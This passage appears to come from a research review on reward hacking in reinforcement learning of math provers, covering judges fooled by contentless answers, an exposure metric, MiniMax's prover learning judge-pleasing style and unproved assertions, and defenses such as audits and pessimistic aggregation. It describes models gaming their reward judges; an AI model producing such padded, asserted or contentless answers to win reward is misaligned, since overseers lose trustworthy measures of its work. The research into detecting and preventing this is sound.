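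Larger judges were not reliably safer, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of the one they are meant to judge. In support of this, hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its acceptance rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Hiding the question can't work for proofs, because a judge needs the statement being proved. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five lowered the larger model's rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%.

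Judges from 2026 do better, though not uniformly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tried 14 contentless responses on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one response on 1.5% of the problems, another on 0.4% and the rest never. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected nearly everything, except one symbol that it accepted on 84.7% of the problems. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 responses is only about 6%, so the average alone would hide a flaw large enough to ruin a training run.

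### A more accurate judge that failed

A judge can have serious flaws that the model in training never exploits. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small reasoning model to judge answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They also fine-tuned a copy for this task, which raised precision from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%. They then trained a model with each version of the judge.

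With the fine-tuned judge, the reward surged after about 450 training iterations, while GPT-4o's assessment of the trained model's answers fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character or a long string of gibberish. This did not happen with the original judge, although in a separate test that judge accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues guessed that the model in training was too weak to exploit the original judge.

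They also tried a judge that gives a verdict without writing an analysis. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, possibly because a written analysis gives a misleading response more opportunity to steer the judge. But leaving out the analysis is not an easy solution for proofs, because a judge usually needs to work through the argument to find an error.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored answers to grade-school problems from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early.

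### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues offer a more precise explanation than the model's strength. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the model produces the response and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewards it earns per training step:

exposure = N × p × f

On average, a pattern earns N × p × f rewards per step, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of those that follow the pattern, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 ≈ 6 rewards. One that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about 2. Someone who tested the judge without the model would worry more about the second pattern, but the first earns almost three times as many rewards.

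Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 contentless patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. To test this idea, the team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with contentless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the team rotated these amounts across three versions of the model, so a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

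The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of the runs used a model without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight attempts at each of 32 problems per step. The judge supplied the only reward, while a separate program checked the answers, which were all whole numbers. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test responses that were wrong, followed the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

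In all 12 runs where the model exploited a flaw, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs, this was also the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and in only two, the pattern that the model produced most often. In five runs it was neither, so both factors were needed to predict the first pattern.

These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the model. As a check, the team did six more runs, each with its own starting model. They planted two patterns in each and recorded a prediction before training. In one run, the first pattern made up 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The second made up 0.6% of responses and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The model exploited the first pattern, as predicted, and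 the predictions based on exposure were also correct in the other five runs.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure, or around step 45 for an exposure of 6 and step 120 for 2.3. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began about a third earlier. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run.

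Exposure was only slightly better than the judge's acceptance rate at predicting whether the model would exploit a pattern at all. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the acceptance rate 0.937, so testing the judge alone is still worthwhile. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

The results also help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting models with the same two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted two important patterns 63% and 61% of the time, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge, the more accurate of the two, in all three runs and the original in only one.

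Exposure before training does not predict what happens after the model has learned to exploit the first flaw. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first. Once most responses in a group follow a pattern that passes 60% of the time, a response with a pattern that passes 90% of the time gets an above-average reward in expectation, so GRPO reinforces it.

No model exploited the judge in the three runs without planted patterns. The experiments therefore show which flaw a model exploits first among those its proofs already trigger, but they provide little evidence about how a model comes to trigger a new one.

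### Why hard problems make exploitation likelier

In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, all the exploitation happened on hard problems. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems used. Hard problems were those the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it solved five to seven times. The model exploited the judge only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and on neither set in the other five.

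GRPO's advantage formula suggests why. If the judge accepts a share q of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An accepted response has an advantage of about 2.5 on a hard problem where the judge accepts one response in eight, and about 0.5 on an easy problem where it accepts six in eight. (These values are slightly lower than in the earlier examples because the standard deviation here divides by 7 instead of 8.) An accepted error therefore changes the model almost five times as much on the hard problem. The difference was smaller in the actual runs. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two thirds of those to easy ones, so accepted errors had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems.

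A contentless response also has to compete with the model's honest attempts. If the judge accepts it with probability f, its average advantage is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose f is 0.6. On hard problems with q = 0.2, this gives +1.0, so the response becomes more common. On easy problems with q = 0.65, it gives about −0.1, so the response becomes less common, even though the judge is just as easy to fool. This explains why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on the easy problems.

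The hard and easy problems also came from two collections in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But the formulas apply to any reward, and the second is worrying for proofs. If a judge accepts only 2% of the attempts at a very hard theorem, a type of flawed proof that passes 10% of the time still earns more than the average.

### How much damage exploitation does

A model that exploits a flaw may still learn the task, or it may forget how to do it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Errors the model could learn to trigger were much more harmful.

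In one experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opening, the model kept calculating, since the opening can come before a correct calculation. Accuracy rose for a while and then stopped improving at about 64%. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model wrote something that looked like a program and invented its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the exact checker.

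Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that responses containing a pattern would have had under the exact checker. When this average was positive for a common pattern, training tended to stall, because almost every response eventually earned a reward and GRPO had no differences in reward left to compare. When it was negative for a common pattern, accuracy tended to collapse. Rare patterns with a negative average usually disappeared.

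A judge's initial error rate can therefore be misleading. Another flawed checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. When the team made it accept near misses on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the final result was worse because the model learned to err consistently in that direction.

### Training with deliberately flawed checkers

Arithmetic checkers assess only the final answer, but a proof judge must also assess the reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a program can score reasons exactly. A set of rules determines whether to allow or block a software agent's request, based on ten features such as the agent's role and the tool requested. The model has to explain which features caused the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can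 work out which features mattered.

The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps. The reward came from the exact checker in the control runs and from one of several flawed checkers in the others. The exact checker scored every response in all runs. The table shows the true scores on new sets of rules, where 1 is perfect. Entries with two values come from two runs.

| Checker used as the reward | True score after training |
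|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.731 |
| Exact checker | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

One checker gave full marks to any list of features that was enough to determine the decision, however many unnecessary features it included. The model learned to pad its lists, and in one late response it cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the flawed checker gave a score of 0.940 while the true score was 0.667. A proof-grading scheme would have a similar flaw if it gave marks for the required steps but deducted none for false claims around them.

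The checker that looked only at the decision failed differently, because almost every response had the right decision and 137 of the 150 training steps therefore gave the model nothing to learn from. Random misreading did about as much damage as padding, which seems to conflict with what Egashira and colleagues found. The difference may be due to the high error rate and the fixed training length of 150 steps. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, about 80% of responses contained at least one misreading.

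Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because the result comes from a single run and the judge's task was easy. The judge had to identify which features the explanation cited, and a program then checked whether they were the right ones, whereas a proof judge has to decide whether the reasons are valid.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment in ten more runs across eight configurations, the true score ended below the exact-checker control's in every run, and clearly so in seven. The shortfall was between 0.02 and 0.10, much smaller than the 0.22 in the original runs. Five attempts to explain why it was smaller failed, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

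### What remains unknown about proofs

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The experiments described above used short answers or a task with fixed rules, whereas the judge that Shao and colleagues trained for DeepSeekMath-V2 has to assess a whole argument without a reference solution.

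A judge that looks for gaps in a proof seems unlikely to accept a lone punctuation mark. It is more likely to miss subtle gaps in plausible arguments, or to mistake a style of writing for rigor. Provers already make unjustified leaps, so researchers would not need to plant such patterns. Suppose a batch contains 2,048 proofs, as in Nemotron's training, and 20% of them rely on a certain kind of unjustified leap. If the judge misses that leap 5% of the time, it will reward about 20 of these proofs per batch.

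A leap in a proof has to fit the argument around it, unlike a contentless phrase, which is the same on every problem. The judge may catch a leap in one proof and miss it in the next, which could make the pattern harder to reinforce. Leaps also occur in proofs that are otherwise good, so a prover that exploits them might stop improving rather than lose its ability. None of these experiments measured how often a prover produces either pattern, how often a judge accepts it, or how these rates change during training.

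A judge's false-positive rate can also rise without exploitation, because a better prover's mistakes are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside reinforcement learning in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on proofs. They trained a prover on formal proofs, using Lean's verdict when it arrived in time and a faster learned judge's prediction otherwise. In a separate test on proofs by other provers, the learned judge agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time. The prover still solved 62.2% of a set of contest-style problems on the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for one trained with Lean alone. However, training made only one pass through the problems,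 and Lean's verdicts may have limited the damage from the judge's errors, so this is weak evidence about training on a learned judge alone.

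## When style earns reward in place of correctness

A judge that overrates a proof for its style makes a less obvious mistake than one that rewards a contentless response, because the same style often accompanies good mathematics. At the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), human graders consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models. Its proofs also earned 95% of the points, compared with 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. A judge that has seen many proofs can therefore do fairly well by treating polish as a sign of correctness, until training makes polish common in wrong proofs too.

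There is good evidence that judges reward style in place of correctness. Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 proofs on which their o3 judge's grade changed most when it received a reference solution and a marking scheme. 80% of them had a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental logical error. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with 48 experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. Experts marked proofs down for broken logic and missing assumptions, while judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.16, and accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro, which agreed best with the experts across the range of subjects, showed no such preference,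 so the densely typeset proofs probably weren't just better.

Confident wording has a similar effect on AI reviewers of scientific papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six reviewers on papers rewritten to sound more or less confident. All six gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence. Rewriting papers to sound more like a native speaker's work left those scores largely unchanged, but raised some reviewers' scores for clarity.

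The evidence that judges favor longer answers is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested preferences for length and completeness separately by having judges compare an answer with a padded copy, and a complete answer with a shortened one. Three of the five judges clearly preferred the padded copy. A Claude model slightly penalized padding but preferred the complete answer to the shortened one 96% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no bias toward longer answers in 21 judges, none of which exceeded 0.011 on its measure, but it used general chat questions and cautions against applying the result to other tasks.

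Even a judge's small bias toward style can matter in training, because GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards. If every attempt at a problem is worthless but the judge scores those with neat headings slightly higher, training reinforces them as strongly as if they alone had been correct. When no attempt contains much correct mathematics, the judge may have little except style to reward.

### Clear writing and hidden gaps

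Suppose the task is to prove that √2 + √3 is irrational. Here is a flawed attempt:

> √2 and √3 are irrational. The sum of two irrational numbers is irrational. So √2 + √3 is irrational.

And here is the same argument in a more impressive style:

> We are given the real numbers √2 and √3. Step 1: Neither 2 nor 3 is a perfect square, so both roots are irrational. Step 2: By the standard properties of irrational numbers, it can be shown that their sum is irrational. Verification: √2 + √3 = 3.14626…, and the decimals do not repeat. This completes the rigorous proof.

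The conclusion is true, but both versions depend on a false rule. The numbers √2 and 2 − √2 are both irrational, yet their sum is 2, which is rational. The first version states the rule, so a reader can look for a counterexample. The second refers to "standard properties" without naming any, so the reader has no specific claim to refute. Its verification also proves nothing, because no finite number of decimals can show that they never repeat. Step 1 does add a real reason, but only for the easy part. Both versions deserve about the same low mark, and a judge that scores the second higher is rewarding its style.

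The same headings could help in a correct proof. Step 1 would suppose that s = √2 + √3 is rational. Step 2 would square it to get s² = 5 + 2√6, so that √6 = (s² − 5)/2 would also be rational, which is false. The headings would separate the assumption from the calculation that contradicts it. A stylistic feature should be judged by whether it makes the claim on which the conclusion depends easier or harder to find. Brevity can make that claim harder to find. When Qu and colleagues had a team member compare several models' proofs by hand, the evaluator found that the concise style of a model called Nomos-1 could read elegantly but made hidden mistakes harder to detect.

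### The MiniMax M2 case

MiniMax gives the most detailed account of a prover drifting toward the style its judge rewards. While developing M2, the predecessor of M3, the company trained a prover against a single judge with a grading scheme. The training metrics seemed to keep improving. MiniMax then compared the judge's scores with a separate scorer's and looked at how the proofs had changed.

| Measure | Early | Late |
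|---|---|---|
| Solutions scored at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 by the separate scorer | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Visible length, in characters | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Solutions opening with "To prove" or "To solve" | 80% | 10% |
| Solutions opening with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Numbered step headings and "Verification" sections also spread until they appeared in 70–80% of solutions. MiniMax concluded that the model had learned the surface style its judge scored highly and was not really getting better at mathematics.

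The paper describes four patterns. Solutions grew longer, which makes them more likely to contain the key terms in a grading scheme and to look sufficiently argued. They copied the layout of reference solutions and grading schemes, including fixed headings and a section for the final answer. At critical points, the prover wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" or "after simplification" instead of doing the hard derivation. Its wording gradually moved toward phrasing that the particular judge scored highly.

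Asserting the hard step without proving it is the most damaging of these habits, because it removes the part of the proof the problem is meant to test. In the earlier problem about the number of divisors, the grading scheme gives marks for concluding that the sequence is bounded. A prover that can't show this might write "it can be shown that no term exceeds 2c + 2." The bound is correct, so a judge that looks for the expected conclusion may award the marks. MiniMax says people easily catch such gaps, but its judge sometimes scored solutions that had them too highly.

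The striking change in openings is weaker evidence of exploitation. A reward for a whole solution reinforces everything in it, so a harmless phrase can spread because it appears in solutions that score well for other reasons. MiniMax reports no test of whether the judge preferred "We are given," such as swapping the openings of finished solutions and scoring them again. Longer solutions might also have included steps that earlier ones left out.

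The rise from 2.9% to 8.0% is more direct evidence, but these are percentages of all solutions, not of wrong ones, so they aren't false-positive rates in the usual sense. Their meaning depends on what share of solutions scored highly in training, which MiniMax doesn't report. If that share stayed at 30%, the separate scorer's rejection rate for high-scoring solutions rose from about 10% to about 27%. If the share grew from 20% to 50%, the rejection rate barely changed, from 14.5% to 16%, and the prover may have improved a good deal. MiniMax concludes that the prover did not improve, but only summarizes the analysis behind that conclusion.

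MiniMax doesn't explain how its separate "independent oracle scorer" worked, but it was not a panel of mathematicians. If it was a language model, it may have shared some of the judge's weaknesses, as the outside jury did with Nemotron's judges at the 2026 IMO. In that case, the true proportion of overrated solutions would be higher. If the scorer was too strict, the proportion would be lower. This is one developer's account of one model, and nobody outside the company has the data to check it.

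### A controlled study of biased judges

MiniMax could not tell which features its judge was rewarding or exactly when the prover began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment in which they knew the bias in advance. They treat a judge's score J as a sum of three parts:

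J = r + B + ε

Here r is the true quality of the response, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. Unlike noise, bias consistently favors the same kinds of response. Reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises while the average of r stays flat or falls.

In practice nobody can observe r or B, so the researchers added a bias of their own. One judge graded each response against a checklist, a second checked for a chosen feature, and the reward was the first judge's score plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with one feature per run. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

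Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, to explain why some biases took hold sooner than others. The odds of a feature are the share of responses with it divided by the share without it, and the ratio is the odds among successful responses divided by the odds among unsuccessful ones. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain the feature, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A value below 1 means the feature is less common in successful responses.

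| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

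Within each task, the model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good responses. A plausible reason is that training for quality makes such a feature more common even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise, which was more typical of poor responses, took the longest to find and did the most damage. Without any added bias, training raised the test score from 31.7 to 33.3 on instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 on health. All three biased runs on instructions ended below the untrained model, but two of the three on health ended slightly above it, so a model can improve at a task and exploit its judge in the same run.

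Six runs are too few to be sure that the odds ratio is the cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model didn't exploit the other two biases because it rarely produced the features involved, which fits the earlier finding that exposure determines what a model exploits first. A feature could therefore take hold early just because it is common.

The model was also slower to exploit the output format after discovering it. In the other five runs, the feature's prevalence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, but the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the format correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on the speed of exploitation.

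These results suggest that headings and explicit steps, which often accompany good proofs, are among the first features a prover would exploit. But the study did not involve training on proofs, its bonus was large and explicit, and its measure of true quality was another language model's score. It shows how a known bias can spread, but it does not measure how strongly real proof judges favor any style.

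### A check that found little exploitation

Qu and colleagues looked for the same problem in QED-Nano and found no clear evidence of it. In the hand-check mentioned earlier, a member of their team evaluated proofs for 14 problems, each attempted once by QED-Nano alone and once with DeepSeek's style of search. The evaluator found the proofs better structured and easier to follow than those of the other small models in the comparison.

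The evaluator and Gemini disagreed widely only once, over the long geometry calculation in Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO. Gemini gave the proof found by search 7 points, and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof used the letter D for both a point and a number, contained a wrong formula, and skipped major steps, at one point citing a "straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification." MiniMax describes the same pattern of assertions in place of the difficult steps. QED-Nano's single attempt at the problem had only minor errors, and the evaluator gave it 6 points, so the search had replaced a nearly correct proof with a bad one.

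Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often try similar calculations on the problem. The important question is whether training made such assertions more common, but they don't report how often these appeared before and after reinforcement learning.

The smaller disagreements had more to do with mathematics than with style. The evaluator thought the marks for five of the 14 single attempts were too generous. One proof had missed valid solutions, and another earned credit only because its grading scheme was too lenient. The check was also incomplete, because the evaluator trusted Gemini's verdict on one long coordinate calculation.

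Several things could explain why MiniMax saw so much more exploitation. One is that QED-Nano's check was small. If 8% of its proofs had been badly overrated, a random sample of 28 would still include at most one of them about a third of the time. The evaluator also compared the proofs with Gemini's marks, although a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, had supplied the rewards during training. A prover could have learned to get undeserved high marks from GPT-OSS-20B without getting them from Gemini.

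QED-Nano's training may also have given the model fewer ways to exploit the judge. The judge's instructions say to give credit for a claim only if the proof adequately justifies it, which targets steps asserted without justification. MiniMax doesn't publish the instructions for its M2 judge. QED-Nano had also imitated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs before reinforcement learning, so its attempts may already have looked alike, leaving the judge few differences in style to reward. Many of its early attempts also ran past the length limit, which pushed it to write less. No experiment has tested any of these explanations separately.

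Imitation can also lead a prover to write long, cluttered proofs, even without a judge. Yang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 to write proofs using another model's examples, then had an expert review its solutions to the 2025 IMO problems. Some were longer than necessary, with extra steps and leftover traces of the model's working. Such proofs are therefore not enough to show that a prover is exploiting its judge.

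### Proof quality beyond correctness

A proof can be correct and still be tedious or hard to follow, so developers may eventually want to reward good style for its own sake. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure quality separately from correctness. They had 13 leading models write full solutions to 382 contest problems, then compared the models on five properties: conciseness, avoidance of heavy calculation, simplicity of ideas, variety of methods, and the ability to use a requested method.

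Conciseness is measured by how much another model can shorten a proof without changing its logic. A proof cut from 700 words to 200 has a ratio of 3.5, the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose proofs were the least concise. This measure is fairer than a word count because some theorems need long proofs.

Four of these five properties correlated only weakly with accuracy, between 0.2 and 0.4, so a judge that relied on them to decide which proofs are correct would often be wrong. The fifth, the ability to use a requested method, had a correlation of 0.89, as expected, since an attempt counted only if it was correct.

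The main comparisons included only solutions that had passed a correctness check. When Petrov and colleagues dropped this requirement, the ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 comparisons with their earlier ratings, while those of the other eight rose in 26 of 32. Weaker models often wrote high-level arguments that looked simple and elegant because they left out the difficult parts. A reward for elegance that did not first require correctness would have favored such proofs. The ratings come partly from language models, with GPT-OSS-120B judging calculation and simplicity, but the shift is large and consistent.

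Asking models for shorter proofs lowered their accuracy, by a median of 5.5 percentage points for a mild request and 10.9 for a stronger one. The worst-affected model lost 31.7 points. To save space, the models skipped critical steps or asserted them without proof. MiniMax had found the same fault in proofs that were growing longer.

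## Detecting and preventing exploitation of the judge

MiniMax used a second scorer to confirm that M2 was drifting toward its judge's preferences. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a September 2026 paper by Moya, Thornley and Lin, proves that developers cannot guarantee that they will detect such a problem without an outside source of information. If the judge never changes and supplies all the feedback, a run that rewards only correct solutions and a run that rewards many wrong ones can leave identical records.

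### What the training record cannot reveal

The proof assumes that every solution is either correct or incorrect and that the judge gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. It also assumes that the problems and the judge stay the same throughout training, and that the judge accepts every correct solution, so its only mistakes are accepted errors, meaning incorrect solutions that it rewards.

A judge may accept two proofs of the same problem, A and B, when both are correct or when A is correct but B relies on a false lemma. It gives both proofs a 1 in either case, so with the same random choices, training produces the same attempts, rewards and updates. Any alarm that depends only on this record must go off in both cases or in neither, even if the record is longer and includes every parameter and probability. An alarm that catches the false lemma 80% of the time will therefore also go off 80% of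 the time when both proofs are correct.

Knowing that one of the proofs is wrong doesn't help either, because the record is the same whether the wrong one is A or B. Any guess about which is wrong therefore fails in one of the two cases. An update that makes the wrong proof that was accepted rarer in one case makes the correct proof rarer in the other.

This result rules out a guarantee, but a monitor may still work in practice. The proof of the result allows any accepted solution to be right or wrong, whereas in mathematics the text of a solution determines whether it is correct, and a good reader can find B's false lemma. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can distinguish the cases, but the reader has to supply that knowledge because the rewards don't contain it.

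The average reward can rise while the share of correct proofs falls, if the judge accepts more wrong proofs. Let p be the share of attempts that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) of all attempts are both accepted and correct. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and q rises from 0.3 to 0.4, this share rises from 42% to 48%. If q rises to 0.5 instead, the share falls to 40%, although the average reward is the same as when q rises to 0.4.

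In the simplest case, the model chooses between one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, and can adjust each separately. Training then strengthens the two accepted responses in proportion to how often the model already produces them, so q grows if the error is the more common of the two. In a real model, changing one response also changes others. For this case, Moya and colleagues assume that training follows the exact slope of the average reward, and show that q grows when

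(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the average directions in parameter space that make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if moving from rejected toward correct responses also favors accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so accepted errors help reinforce themselves.

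In one simulation, the first term started at −1 and the second at 4q, which put the tipping point at q = 0.25. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### Audits

An audit is a trusted check of a solution that the judge has accepted. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change to the parameters would make accepted errors more common, then update the parameters in the opposite direction. If they audit a random quarter of the accepted responses, they count each error four times, which makes the estimate right on average but noisy. A refinement called projected audit correction removes the part of this update that would slow the growth in the acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate holds steady while accepted errors become less common, correct accepted responses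 must become more common.

They tested this on the digit task described earlier, in which the checker looks only at the last of six pairs. Each prompt included a hint with a correct last pair but a mistake in the earlier digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. A small model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then trained for 20 rounds with GRPO. The table shows the results on new prompts.

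| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With a quarter of them audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 checks per run. The projection mainly sped up progress. The simpler correction without it did equally well in the end, with 98.4% correct under full auditing and 96.1% when only a quarter of the accepted responses were audited.

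This setting was favorable for audits because the model had already learned the right method, copying the hint was easy to recognize and suppress, and a program did the audits without mistakes. Proofs can go wrong in many ways, and audits that catch one kind of error may do nothing about another. Auditing proofs would also be expensive. If a judge accepted 20% of a batch of 2,048 proofs, auditing a quarter of those would require about 100 expert checks per batch.

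The theorem is still a useful way to compare defenses, because it draws attention to what each one adds to the judge's existing feedback.

| Defense | What it adds about correctness |
|---|---|
| Limits on how the model changes | Nothing |
| Rewriting proofs into one format | Nothing, but it hides features that may mislead the judge |
| Running the same judge again | Errors that it finds only some of the time |
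| Using different judges | Errors that the first judge misses, if the others don't miss them too |
| Monitoring length and style | Clues about which proofs to check |
| Retraining the judge | Whatever the source of the new labels knows |
| Human spot checks | Direct labels, with some mistakes |

### Accepting only what every judgment accepts

Pessimistic aggregation combines several judgments of a proof by accepting it only if all are favorable, or by using the lowest score. A real error that the judge finds in only one of eight readings then counts against the proof, whereas a majority vote would ignore it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that majority voting hardly improved a judge on contest proofs, while the pessimistic rule kept improving it as they added judgments.

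The best version reads the whole proof first, then concentrates on each half and each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5 mini judging 1,000 solutions, the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%, and the reported scores imply that the share of wrong solutions accepted fell from about 34% to 18%. Only solutions with full marks counted as correct, so some of the "wrong" ones had only small flaws.

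Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 rejected a solution that human graders had marked correct. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed. In another nine, it had objected to minor flaws, and in the other two its objections made no sense. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 such rejections made no sense. The pessimistic rule rejects a solution if any error is reported, so it suits a judge that rarely reports errors that aren't there.

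The number of correct proofs rejected depends on how many judgments must agree. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 proofs, 50 of them correct, and a judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. It assumes that errors are independent across judgments.

| Judgments that must all accept | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct |
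|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 2 | 41 | 10 | 81% |
| 4 | 33 | 0.1 | 99.7% |
| 8 | 22 | 0 | Nearly 100% |

The second judgment is worthwhile because it removes 85 wrong proofs and only about four correct ones. The proofs removed by going from four judgments to eight are almost all correct.

Real judgments are far from independent. When Kong and colleagues required eight judgments to agree, their judge's false-positive rate fell only from 23% to 15%, and the judge still accepted 79% of correct proofs. With independent errors, the false-positive rate would have been close to zero, but the judge would have accepted only 19% of correct proofs. At the measured rates, the judge would accept about 40 of the 50 correct proofs in the example and 143 of the 950 wrong ones, so more than three quarters of the rewarded proofs would still be wrong.

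None of these tests used the pessimistic rule as a reward in training. The combined judge is still fixed during training, so the theorem applies to it too. It may accept fewer errors at first, but the record can't show whether the prover is learning to produce more of the errors it accepts.

### MiniMax's four layers

MiniMax built its defenses for M3 around the view that a reward for proofs should avoid false positives first, even if it rejects more correct work. Each proof passes through four layers:

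1. A program looks for obviously abnormal output, such as an extremely long solution or raw working that the model hasn't turned into a proof. These get a reward of 0 without reaching a judge.
2. A language model rewrites the remaining proofs in a standard format, so that headings and stock phrases have less influence on the score.
3. Three judge configurations, drawn from two models, score the proof from 0 to 1. Some use a grading scheme, while others have to look for errors without one.
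4. The lowest score becomes the reward.

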